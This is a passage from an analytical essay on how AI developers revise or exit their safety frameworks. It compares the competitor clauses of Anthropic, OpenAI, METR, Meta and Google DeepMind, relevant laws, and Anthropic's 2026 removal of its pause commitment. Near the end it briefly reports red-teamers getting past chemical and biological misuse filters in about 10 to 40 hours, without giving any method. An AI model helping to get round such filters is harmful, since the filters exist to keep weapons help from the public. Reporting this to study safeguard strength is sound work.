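Respondents had no way to check these accusations, and two of the politicians were fictional, so they had no real motives. Respondents penalized whichever politicians were accused. This is a problem for honest developers, because a critic can always say that a company wanted the money. If every reversal draws the same accusation, publicity won't help people tell good reasons from bad ones.

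A developer might do better by asking outsiders to examine its reasons before it announces them. Since neutral critics hurt politicians more than partisan ones did, neutral supporters might also help more, though Robison did not test this. The experiments recorded how ordinary citizens reacted to a few paragraphs. Regulators, large customers and a developer's own staff have more time and better information, so they may judge a stated reason more accurately.

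### How savers choose an exit

A saver who locks up money makes a promise to herself. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines, then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their money until a date or savings target they picked. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 people (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings in the group offered the account, including those who declined it, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

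Clients could withdraw early after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but had to bring proof, such as a hospital bill or a death certificate. This is a small-scale appeal to exception, and it suggests that a commitment can change behaviour without being absolute. The experiment can't show how much the exception helped or hurt, because every locked account had the same one.

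Beshears and colleagues (2020) varied how easily savers could withdraw money early in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* They gave about a thousand American adults money to divide between an ordinary account and a restricted one. The restricted account, assigned at random, charged a 10% penalty for early withdrawal, charged 20%, or allowed no early withdrawal. When both accounts paid the same interest, people put roughly 39% of their money into the restricted account if the penalty was 10%, 45% if it was 20%, and 56% if they could not withdraw early.

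A person who expected no temptation would have little reason to prefer a stricter account, so the researchers conclude that some participants knew they would be tempted and wanted protection from it. This complicates the usual argument that people will join a commitment only if it is easy to leave. A higher penalty did not reduce deposits in any of the comparisons.

These savers could divide their money, however, so someone worried about an emergency could lock up half and keep the rest available. For a developer, the counterpart would again be a fixed minimum set of safeguards, with freedom to decide on anything beyond it. The experiment would be a poor guide to what a developer would accept if it had to choose one level of firmness for its whole framework.

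When the restricted account paid more interest than the ordinary one, the preference for strict terms weakened. Some people were choosing the account for the interest, so their deposits were weaker evidence that they wanted protection from temptation. Praise may likewise make signing a safety pledge weaker evidence of commitment, by attracting signatories who have little desire to be bound.

### Commitments too weak to hold

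Savers who want to bind themselves can still misjudge how large a penalty they need. John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings account with regular instalments. Each client chose a savings plan and the penalty for falling behind. About 27% of those offered the account accepted. Average bank savings rose considerably, but 55% of the clients who opened an account defaulted and paid the penalty they had set.

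John suggests that the penalties may have been too low. Suppose a client expects that skipping her instalments will be worth 100 pesos to her, so she sets a penalty of 150. When the time comes, skipping is worth 200, so she pays the penalty and doesn't build a savings habit. A penalty of 250 would have kept her saving, and without any commitment she would not have lost the 150 pesos. Some clients may have defaulted for other reasons, such as an unexpected loss of income. But clients who seemed fully aware of their self-control problems were less likely to open the account, which is consistent with the idea that they could see it was too weak for them.

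A developer could make the same mistake in good faith. If it sets the penalty for leaving its safety framework when its next model is two years away, it may underestimate how much it will want to release that model. It can guard against this by letting someone else set the penalty, or at least by estimating in advance what a few months' lead would be worth.

A company also has less incentive than a saver to choose an effective penalty. John's clients lost their own money when their commitments failed, but when a safety commitment fails, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. A developer, unlike a saver, can therefore benefit from choosing a penalty that sounds serious but would not stop it from breaking the commitment.

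### Research plans as a working revision log

Scientists have more practice than AI companies at changing public plans. A researcher who preregisters a study posts a dated plan in a public archive before seeing the data. In it, she might state how many people she will test, whom she will exclude and which statistical analysis she will run. Preregistration is meant to limit rationalization, since after seeing the results she may sincerely think that the best analysis is the one that supports her theory.

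A researcher may change her archived plan if she tells readers. The plan and the disclosed changes together form a revision log, a public, dated record of what someone changed in a commitment and why. Disclosure is a lighter burden than the exit penalties that economists model, so researchers with honest reasons for a change should have little cause to avoid it.

Many researchers don't fully disclose how they departed from their plans, whether deliberately or not. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two of the 27 preregistered studies in these articles followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none. Most of the deviations concerned sample size,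 the rules for excluding people and the statistical analysis, all of which can change a study's result.

These researchers had volunteered to preregister, and anyone could compare their articles with their plans, so it's unlikely that most of them were trying to deceive anyone. Preregistration was new to psychology, and some may have forgotten details of their plans or thought a change too minor to mention. The audit is small and covers one journal, but it shows that people can break a promise to disclose changes without bad intentions, and that a reader who sees no disclosed changes can't assume there were none.

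### Switched outcomes and reluctant editors

In medicine, the changes can affect which treatments patients receive. Suppose researchers testing a heart drug promise to count deaths. The drug does not reduce deaths, but patients who took it left hospital slightly sooner, so the researchers report that instead. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes and the drug does nothing, there is about a 64% chance that at least one outcome passes the usual 5% test by luck. Readers who don't know about the switch will think more highly of the drug than they should.

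*COMPare: A Prospective Cohort Study Correcting and Monitoring 58 Misreported Trials in Real Time* (Goldacre et al., 2019) looked for such switches in 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. On average, a trial correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes it had specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. Trials also added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without declaring them as new.

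Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about the 58 trials (87% of the total) that needed correcting. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to disclose and explain any change of outcome, but the team found that some editors misunderstood it.

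Comparing lists of outcomes is arguably a crude test. A registry entry may leave out details that appear in the full protocol, and only 29 of the 67 trials had made a pre-trial protocol public. A trial may also change an outcome for a good medical reason, but the reporting standard allows this only if the authors disclose the change.

The frequency of such switches varies widely. The TARG Meta-Research Group (2023) pooled earlier audits in *Estimating the Prevalence of Discrepancies between Study Registrations and Publications* and estimated that, in a new group of studies, anywhere from 10% to 68% would have a discrepancy in a primary outcome.

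The detail of the plan seems to matter too. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test results from randomized trials in leading economics journals for signs that researchers had tried different analyses until one passed the 5% test. Registering a trial made no meaningful difference on average, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer of these signs. Researchers chose for themselves whether to write a complete plan, so more careful researchers may explain part of the gap. But a short registration leaves many choices open, and a researcher can make them later without deviating from the registration. Similarly, a safety framework that promises "appropriate safeguards" lets its author choose the safeguards later without breaking the promise.

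### When a deviation is justified

Disclosing a change doesn't make it a good one. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) discusses five situations in which a researcher might reasonably depart from a plan. The examples below are invented.

| Situation | In research | In a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| An unforeseen event | A flood closes the laboratory halfway through the study | The only outside firm that runs a required test goes bankrupt |
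| An error in the plan | The plan gives the wrong formula | The text says 1% where the drafters meant 10% |
| Missing information | The plan does not say what to do with half-finished questionnaires | The framework does not say whether a threshold applies to a model that can use the internet |
| A false assumption behind the analysis | The data do not have the shape that the statistical test requires | A risk estimate treats attacks as independent, but attackers copy each other |
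| A false supporting hypothesis | A film that should make people sad leaves them cheerful | A test that should measure skill at making weapons turns out to measure memory for textbooks |

Lakens also asks how the change affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test, since being in one of these situations is not enough to justify it. A severe test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Replacing a broken measure can make a conclusion more valid, but choosing the replacement after seeing the results can make the test less severe, because the researcher can pick one that supports her theory.

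Suppose a developer promises extra security for any model that scores above 20% on a test of dangerous biology skills. Its new model scores 26%, and the developer then decides that the test is too easy and raises the threshold to 30%. If it is right about the test, the new threshold is more valid. But a developer that wanted to release the model anyway would also have chosen a number above 26%, so scoring below the new threshold is weak evidence that the model is safe.

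The same change would be more convincing if the developer had made it before testing the model, or if people who had not seen the score had chosen the new threshold. If it's too late for that, the developer could report the result under both thresholds and let outsiders run a second test.

A revision log should therefore record when the developer made a change and what it already knew about its models. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) includes a template for researchers that a developer could adapt. It covers the original wording, the change, the reason, the timing and the likely effect on a reader's conclusions.

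### Where companies differ from researchers

Disclosure works well in science because readers who learn afterward that a trial switched its outcomes can still trust the result less or wait for another trial. No similar response is possible once a model has been stolen. For safeguards against irreversible harm, changes would have to be disclosed before they take effect, as they are in treaty law.

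Auditors of research can also see more than outside auditors of safety frameworks can. A journal article reports what the researchers did, so COMPare could check it against the registered plan from outside. Outsiders can compare two versions of a safety framework, but they usually can't see whether the developer ran the promised tests or put the promised security in place. They could catch changes to the text but miss unannounced reinterpretations that leave it unchanged. To catch those, an auditor would need access to the company's internal records.

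The journals could refuse to publish a trial until the researchers explained the changes, but they rarely did, and two of them would not print the auditors' letters. A developer that publishes its own framework in effect fills the roles of both researcher and journal. An outside auditor would need the right to publish its findings without the developer's permission, because otherwise the developer could refuse to publish them, as the two journals did with the letters.

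## What AI safety frameworks and laws say about their own revision

To catch improper changes to a safety framework, a reader first needs to know which changes its text permits. The framework's competitor and revision clauses, which are often in a footnote or an appendix, describe those changes.

### METR's proposal

METR proposed a competitor clause in September 2023, when it introduced the idea of a safety framework. The clause would apply to a developer that had promised to stop scaling, or training ever more powerful models, until its safeguards were ready. If the developer concluded that other developers' scaling was unacceptably risky and that stopping would leave the field to them, it could continue, provided it had first tried every other option. These options might include asking governments to intervene or offering rivals a joint pause. The developer would also have to say openly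 that its own scaling was no longer safe.

This admission penalizes exit because it would alarm customers and invite regulation. It may weigh more heavily on a developer with a bad reason for exiting, so in some cases it might separate honest exits from convenient ones where a flat fine can't. A developer that really believes the field has become dangerous wants governments to know, so the admission partly serves its purpose, whereas one that only wants to sell its next model gains nothing by calling that model unsafe.

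But METR let the developer judge whether it had exhausted the alternatives, and set no minimum for the developer's safeguards. A company in a race also has strong reasons to think badly of its rivals, so it may sincerely reach the required conclusion too early.

### Anthropic's exit in three versions

Anthropic's first framework, published the same month, had a narrower exception. A note allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state or other clearly bad actor was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments. An ordinary commercial rival with a few months' lead would not have met this description.

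Version 2, from October 2024, had a broader escape clause. Under a footnote in section 7.1.7, which governed changes to the policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

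The trigger had changed from a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe to any careless developer. Anthropic also no longer had to consult governments before acting, although it would lobby one government.

Anthropic justified the footnote by appealing to marginal risk, the danger that one developer adds to what others have already created. Suppose one model without safeguards gives terrorists a 2% chance of a successful attack each year, and removing the safeguards from a second model would raise it to 2.2%. The second developer can truthfully say that it adds only 0.2 percentage points. But ten developers who reason this way could each add 0.2 points and together double the risk to 4%.

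Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* previously bound the company unless a competitor behaved dangerously. In version 3.0 (2026), the company promises to delay only if its competitors are well behind or behaving safely, because it thinks pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. The framework separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

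An appendix sets out when Anthropic would delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

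Anthropic would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model could make such an argument. It would then have to match or exceed their overall risk reduction before proceeding. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower expense, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

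The appendix requires no delay when several developers are close together and one of them is careless or merely secretive. Suppose Anthropic has two close rivals, one that publishes a convincing safety case and one that publishes nothing. Anthropic has no strong evidence about the second rival, so its promise to match its competitors does not take effect. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

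A defender could say that states make arms control agreements this way, with each side's restraint depending on the other's. It also gives careful developers a reason to make their safeguards visible, because that could oblige Anthropic to match them. But the duty applies only if all the leading competitors qualify, so one holdout releases Anthropic from it.

Some safeguards don't depend on what competitors do. Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones against people with basic training who seek help with known chemical or biological weapons. The protections include filters on the model's answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security for the model weights. For the most advanced systems, Anthropic promises specific projects, such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical development work, but doesn't commit to an overall level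 of safety.

The definition of a highly capable model matters as much as the wording of the appendix, because it helps determine when Anthropic must delay. Anthropic reworded the corresponding threshold in version 3.1, which took effect 37 days after version 3.0. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

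### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a competitor clause closer to the one in Anthropic's version 2, but with more conditions. The clause covers models that reach either of OpenAI's two capability thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, for example by helping novices make known biological weapons. A "Critical" model opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, for example by helping an expert design a dangerous new pathogen.

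Suppose a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area if it meets four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the reduction.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back up this claim.

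OpenAI can use the exit only if it can confirm what a rival has done, so a secretive rival leaves OpenAI's safeguards in place. Secrecy has the opposite effect under Anthropic's version 3.0, because Anthropic's duty to match its competitors begins only if it can establish that they are safe. AI companies reveal little about unreleased models, so the choice of who bears the burden of missing evidence may matter more than anything else in these clauses.

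The duty to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is meant to prevent what OpenAI calls a "race to the bottom on safety", but it sets only a relative minimum. If the rival has no safeguards, even a weak filter would satisfy it. Several developers with the same clause could all drop to just above the least careful one. The condition that overall risk not meaningfully increase should prevent this, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself and could easily describe a small added risk as not meaningful.

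OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the competitor clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a new model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework does not explain how this fits with the competitor clause. If the group interprets the baseline generously, it could accept weaker safeguards as sufficient, and OpenAI might then see no adjustment to acknowledge.

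OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claimed that the revision set stronger requirements for sufficiently minimizing risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new text clearer than the old but complained that the sections on safeguards mostly set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A developer that decides for itself what is sufficient also seldom needs a formal exit such as the competitor clause.

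OpenAI's High threshold for biology is firmer than it looks because it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. If a rival releases a dangerous model in 2026, OpenAI's own model doesn't count as less dangerous by comparison. If OpenAI compared its model with whatever was on the market, each careless release would raise the threshold for everyone else.

### Exits without conditions

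In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if it could not reduce the risk. The baseline for this commitment can move, because if a rival's model already enables the same outcome, Meta's model arguably doesn't do so uniquely. On that reading, Meta could continue development without invoking an exception or telling anyone that the threshold had moved.

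Google DeepMind's version from the same month was more direct. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively and warned that the company's own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not require the company to confirm what the others had done or to stay above their level. Google DeepMind reasonably argued that one company's safeguards protect the public only a little if others have none. But it said only that its adoption "may depend" on other developers, without specifying what they would have to do for it to be bound.

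The table compares the main competitor clauses. "None" means that the clause, read with the framework's general rules, sets no such requirement.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Notice before effect | Public reasons | Minimum level kept | Duty to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Others' scaling is unacceptably risky and other avenues are exhausted | The developer | None | Admits that its own scaling is no longer safe | None | None |
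| Anthropic, version 1 | Extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | None | None | None | None |
| Anthropic, version 2 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The board, as a policy change | New text published before it takes effect, with no set period | Acknowledges the overall risk | None | None |
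| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No clear lead, and no strong evidence that all close competitors are safe | Chief executive and policy officer; also the board and an outside trust if rivals' risks play a major role | None | Explains the decision in a periodic risk report | Existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons | None, but the duty to delay applies again if its conditions do |
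| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival's High or Critical system lacks comparable safeguards, as rigorously confirmed | Chief executive or delegate, with the board able to reverse | None | Acknowledges the change and supports its claim to be safer than the rival | Above the rival's | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar safeguards | Google DeepMind | None | None | None | None |

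No clause in the table requires a fixed waiting period, and none makes the exit expire. If a careless rival repaired its safeguards after two months, OpenAI could leave its own at the reduced level. A drafter could fix this by adding one sentence that automatically restores the old safeguards once the rival has comparable ones or after ninety days, unless the developer shows again that it meets the conditions. This is much like the WTO's rules for trade safeguards, which limit a safeguard to a fixed term and require new evidence to extend it.

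### Who can rewrite a framework

A developer that can't meet the terms of its competitor clause may be able to change them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

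Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the officer is in charge of implementing. The board must approve the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors.

If the board does nothing, a change goes through at OpenAI but fails at Anthropic. A board that has to vote must at least hear the argument for loosening a safeguard and record its approval, so Anthropic's rule is firmer. However, directors who answer to shareholders may face the same commercial pressure as executives.

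The trust has more power over individual decisions than over the rules. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the trust and the board must both explicitly approve the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. But the trust is only consulted on changes to the policy, so the board could remove the trust's veto even if the trust objected. To protect the veto, Anthropic would have to require the trust's consent to any amendment affecting it.

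Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to give advance notice of changes to its framework. Anthropic promised in the first two versions of its policy to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.0 allows it to publish them the same day. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no timetable, although the 2025 edition includes a list of changes. Both companies therefore explain changes to the public after deciding on them, too late for outsiders to point out a mistake before it matters.

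A revision clause also protects only what is in the text. In version 2 of its policy, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, partly because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. OpenAI describes its list of possible safeguards as illustrative. Both choices are sensible, since a fixed test may be obsolete within months, but they also let staff replace a demanding test with an easier one without amending the framework. At Anthropic, the officer who proposes amendments also interprets the policy, and could therefore reinterpret a rule instead of proposing a new one.

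Anthropic has some checks on this kind of change. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. In each risk report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report, including temporary ones. These descriptions are close to a log of what the company did, which is more useful than a log of changes to the text alone.

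Anthropic also addresses motive directly in one place, its safety roadmap, which is a public list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. The roadmap may change as the company learns more, but Anthropic says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. This is close to the distinction between updating a goal honestly and abandoning it for convenience. The company keeps old roadmaps online, so readers can compare them, but they would still have to take its word for why a goal changed.

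### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to stop further development of any model that reaches the Critical threshold until OpenAI itself has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explained that most of the framework dated back to 2023, when many of the dangers were still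 theoretical.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold. It still linked to the April 2025 framework, so the model seems to have arrived before the update. *Path to Astra* also had a section on the safeguards required for critical capabilities. The framework doesn't say where OpenAI must specify its Critical standard or who must approve it, so OpenAI could argue that a blog post is enough. A promise to halt "until we have specified" something lets the developer decide when the halt ends.

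OpenAI does not appear to have finished the rewrite by mid-November. Its newsroom page, *Safety*, lists no new Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 5 November the company rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Until OpenAI publishes a new framework, outsiders have to judge its Critical models by one written before it had any.

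### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has also applied to developers since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

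This makes a developer's own promises enforceable, but only until the developer changes them. Suppose a company has promised to test every model for biological weapons skills before release. Releasing a model in March without the test would break the law. But the company would apparently comply if it deleted the promise on 1 March, released the model on 5 March, and published its new text and reasons by 31 March. Nobody has to approve the reasons, and the public may not see them until the model has been on sale for weeks.

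The justification still has some value because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A company that invents a test result to justify dropping a safeguard could face a penalty. An attorney general can demand records, whereas survey respondents could not check a politician's explanation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so rationalizations are harder to penalize than lies.

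The one-million-dollar penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company under these duties, and several months' lead over a rival would be worth far more. By the sorting condition, a fine that small would deter a developer from abandoning a commitment only when it had very little to gain by doing so. Bad publicity or a court case might deter more.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and its rule on publishing and justifying material changes is much the same. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This increase resembles the limits on repeated use in trade agreements, but it applies to breaking the rules, not to lawfully loosening a framework.

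The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed rules. Signing it is voluntary but gives developers a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art", and each update must include a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. It must reassess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or is not being followed. It must give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of any update within five business days of confirming it.

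The state-of-the-art requirement gives regulators a standard for judging the new text itself, which California's regulators lack. A developer that removes a safeguard its competitors still use will find it hard to argue that its framework remains state-of-the-art. The standard offers less protection if the whole industry loosens its safeguards at once, because the state of the art depends partly on what leading developers do.

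The possible fines are also much larger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The fines are for breaching the Act, so a company that departs from the Code is not automatically fined. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so companies have had little experience of how strictly it will read the Code.

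None of these laws requires a developer to announce a change publicly before it takes effect, whereas a state must notify its treaty partners beforehand. The laws would be more useful for irreversible risks if they required, say, thirty days' notice before a developer loosens its commitments, with an emergency exception that a regulator could check.

### Two frameworks at one company

The laws regulate changes to the framework that a developer publishes to comply with them, which may not be the framework it is best known for. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The company said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law.

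OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under California's law and a public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Its revision procedure follows those rules, and OpenAI's legal staff oversee updates. OpenAI reassesses the document at least every twelve months. The company presents material updates to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such deadline.

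The Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework also differ in substance. Both describe the same extreme level of cyber capability in almost identical words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development when a model reaches that level, until it has specified suitable safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework bars deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable and allows continued development when the risk is within acceptable levels.

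If OpenAI deleted the halt, its most demanding promise, from the Preparedness Framework, it would not have to change the Frontier Governance Framework. California's requirement to publish a justification within 30 days might therefore not apply, and the halt would then be the promise OpenAI could drop with the fewest legal consequences.

A regulator could contest this reading, since OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details on who approves deployments. California's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk might also cover a developer that advertised a voluntary halt while secretly ignoring it. But the ban would not cover a developer that openly announced it was deleting the commitment, because the announcement would not mislead anyone.

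The voluntary Preparedness Framework is less demanding than the Frontier Governance Framework on some points. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as AI-run campaigns to interfere in elections. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The law appears to be why the Frontier Governance Framework still covers this risk.

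Anthropic similarly separates its documents. It says its Responsible Scaling Policy may serve some legal requirements but is not meant to cover them all, and that separate compliance frameworks address statutory definitions of catastrophic risk.

Companies have a fair reason for keeping a second document alongside their legally required framework. California penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, so each ambitious promise there creates a legal risk that a modest one would avoid. If developers could have only one document, their lawyers would probably cut it down to the legal minimum. A second document lets them promise more, and in some cases they may keep the extra promises for years.

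But those extra promises are then no firmer than they were before the laws existed. Legislators could make them firmer without discouraging developers from making them by applying the rule on justifications to any public commitment about catastrophic risk, while reserving fines for breaches of the legal minimum. A developer could still promise more than the law requires and later change its mind, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons by a deadline and could face a penalty if the reasons were false.

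## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove its most demanding safety promise, which it had made voluntarily. Until this amendment, version 3.0, the company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

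The public record of the revision is unusually full because the person who led it published his reasons at length and critics replied in detail. They argued about whether the change was right, whether Anthropic broke a promise by making it, and how much anyone should trust the company's later commitments. These questions need separate answers, since a company can be right to break a promise and still deserve less trust afterwards.

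### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

| Subject | Earlier framework | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic stops if it can't put adequate safeguards in place | No general promise to stop, only limited ones that depend on competitors |
| Protections against known chemical and biological weapons | In use since May 2025 | Anthropic keeps them at least as strong |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic promises it for more dangerous future models | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry |
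| Automated AI research | Anthropic must argue that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Only a higher threshold remains, and the argument becomes a recommendation to the industry |
| Safety goals | No equivalent | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
| Risk assessment | Reports on particular models and safeguards | Risk Reports on overall risk, covering some models that only staff can use |
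| Outside review | Some expert advice | A full public review, but only if a model is highly capable and the published report omits important information |

The change mostly concerns future safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They say the main change is that Anthropic, which used to treat strong future safeguards as its default, now promises them only if competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead.

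The additions impose some duties. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. Most of its staff can read the full reports. Its roadmap includes a goal of finding more weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them.

When the framework requires outside review, the reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic was already running pilot reviews in February 2026.

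### Promises made in ignorance

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. His post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives his personal views. One commenter complained that the debate had ignored the fortune he stood to gain, through his marriage, from Anthropic's stock-market listing. That interest is a reason to check his arguments where possible, though it doesn't refute them.

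Karnofsky argues that a company that makes a promise before it understands a danger may commit itself to the wrong action. He gives the example of information security, where Anthropic's framework led staff to concentrate on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required them to stop a skilled colleague with authorised access from stealing the weights.

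Karnofsky thinks the filters against biological misuse worked better because the goal was ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, where someone trying for a personal best will finish faster than someone trying for a world record. Security against state-backed thieves was more like the world record. Anthropic's leaders thought they might need it within two years, and he saw no way to achieve it that soon without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much.

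Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, questioned whether even the filters had succeeded. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he estimated that about ten hours of effort would get round the safeguards on practically any model. Another commenter pointed out that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections didn't cover at the time. A researcher involved in that test replied that his team later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work, and reported the flaw, which has since been fixed. The filters therefore seem to have made misuse harder, but it isn't clear from the exchange by how much.

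Some critics accept that Anthropic had to change parts of its framework but object to how much it changed. The commenter aysja wrote that people had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a completely new kind of framework to change dramatically.

Karnofsky's security example supports a smaller revision. If the framework gave too much weight to model theft, Anthropic could have replaced its security requirement with a broader one and still promised to wait until it was met. Ignorance is a reason to remove the promise to wait only if nobody can describe in advance when waiting would be right. Karnofsky believes this is nearly the case. He has a private document on circumstances that might justify Anthropic pausing alone, but he has very little confidence that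 he could turn it into a reliable rule.

### Pressure on the people who assess risk

If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to stop, its staff have a reason to avoid that finding. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expects assessments to be more honest now that their consequences are less severe.

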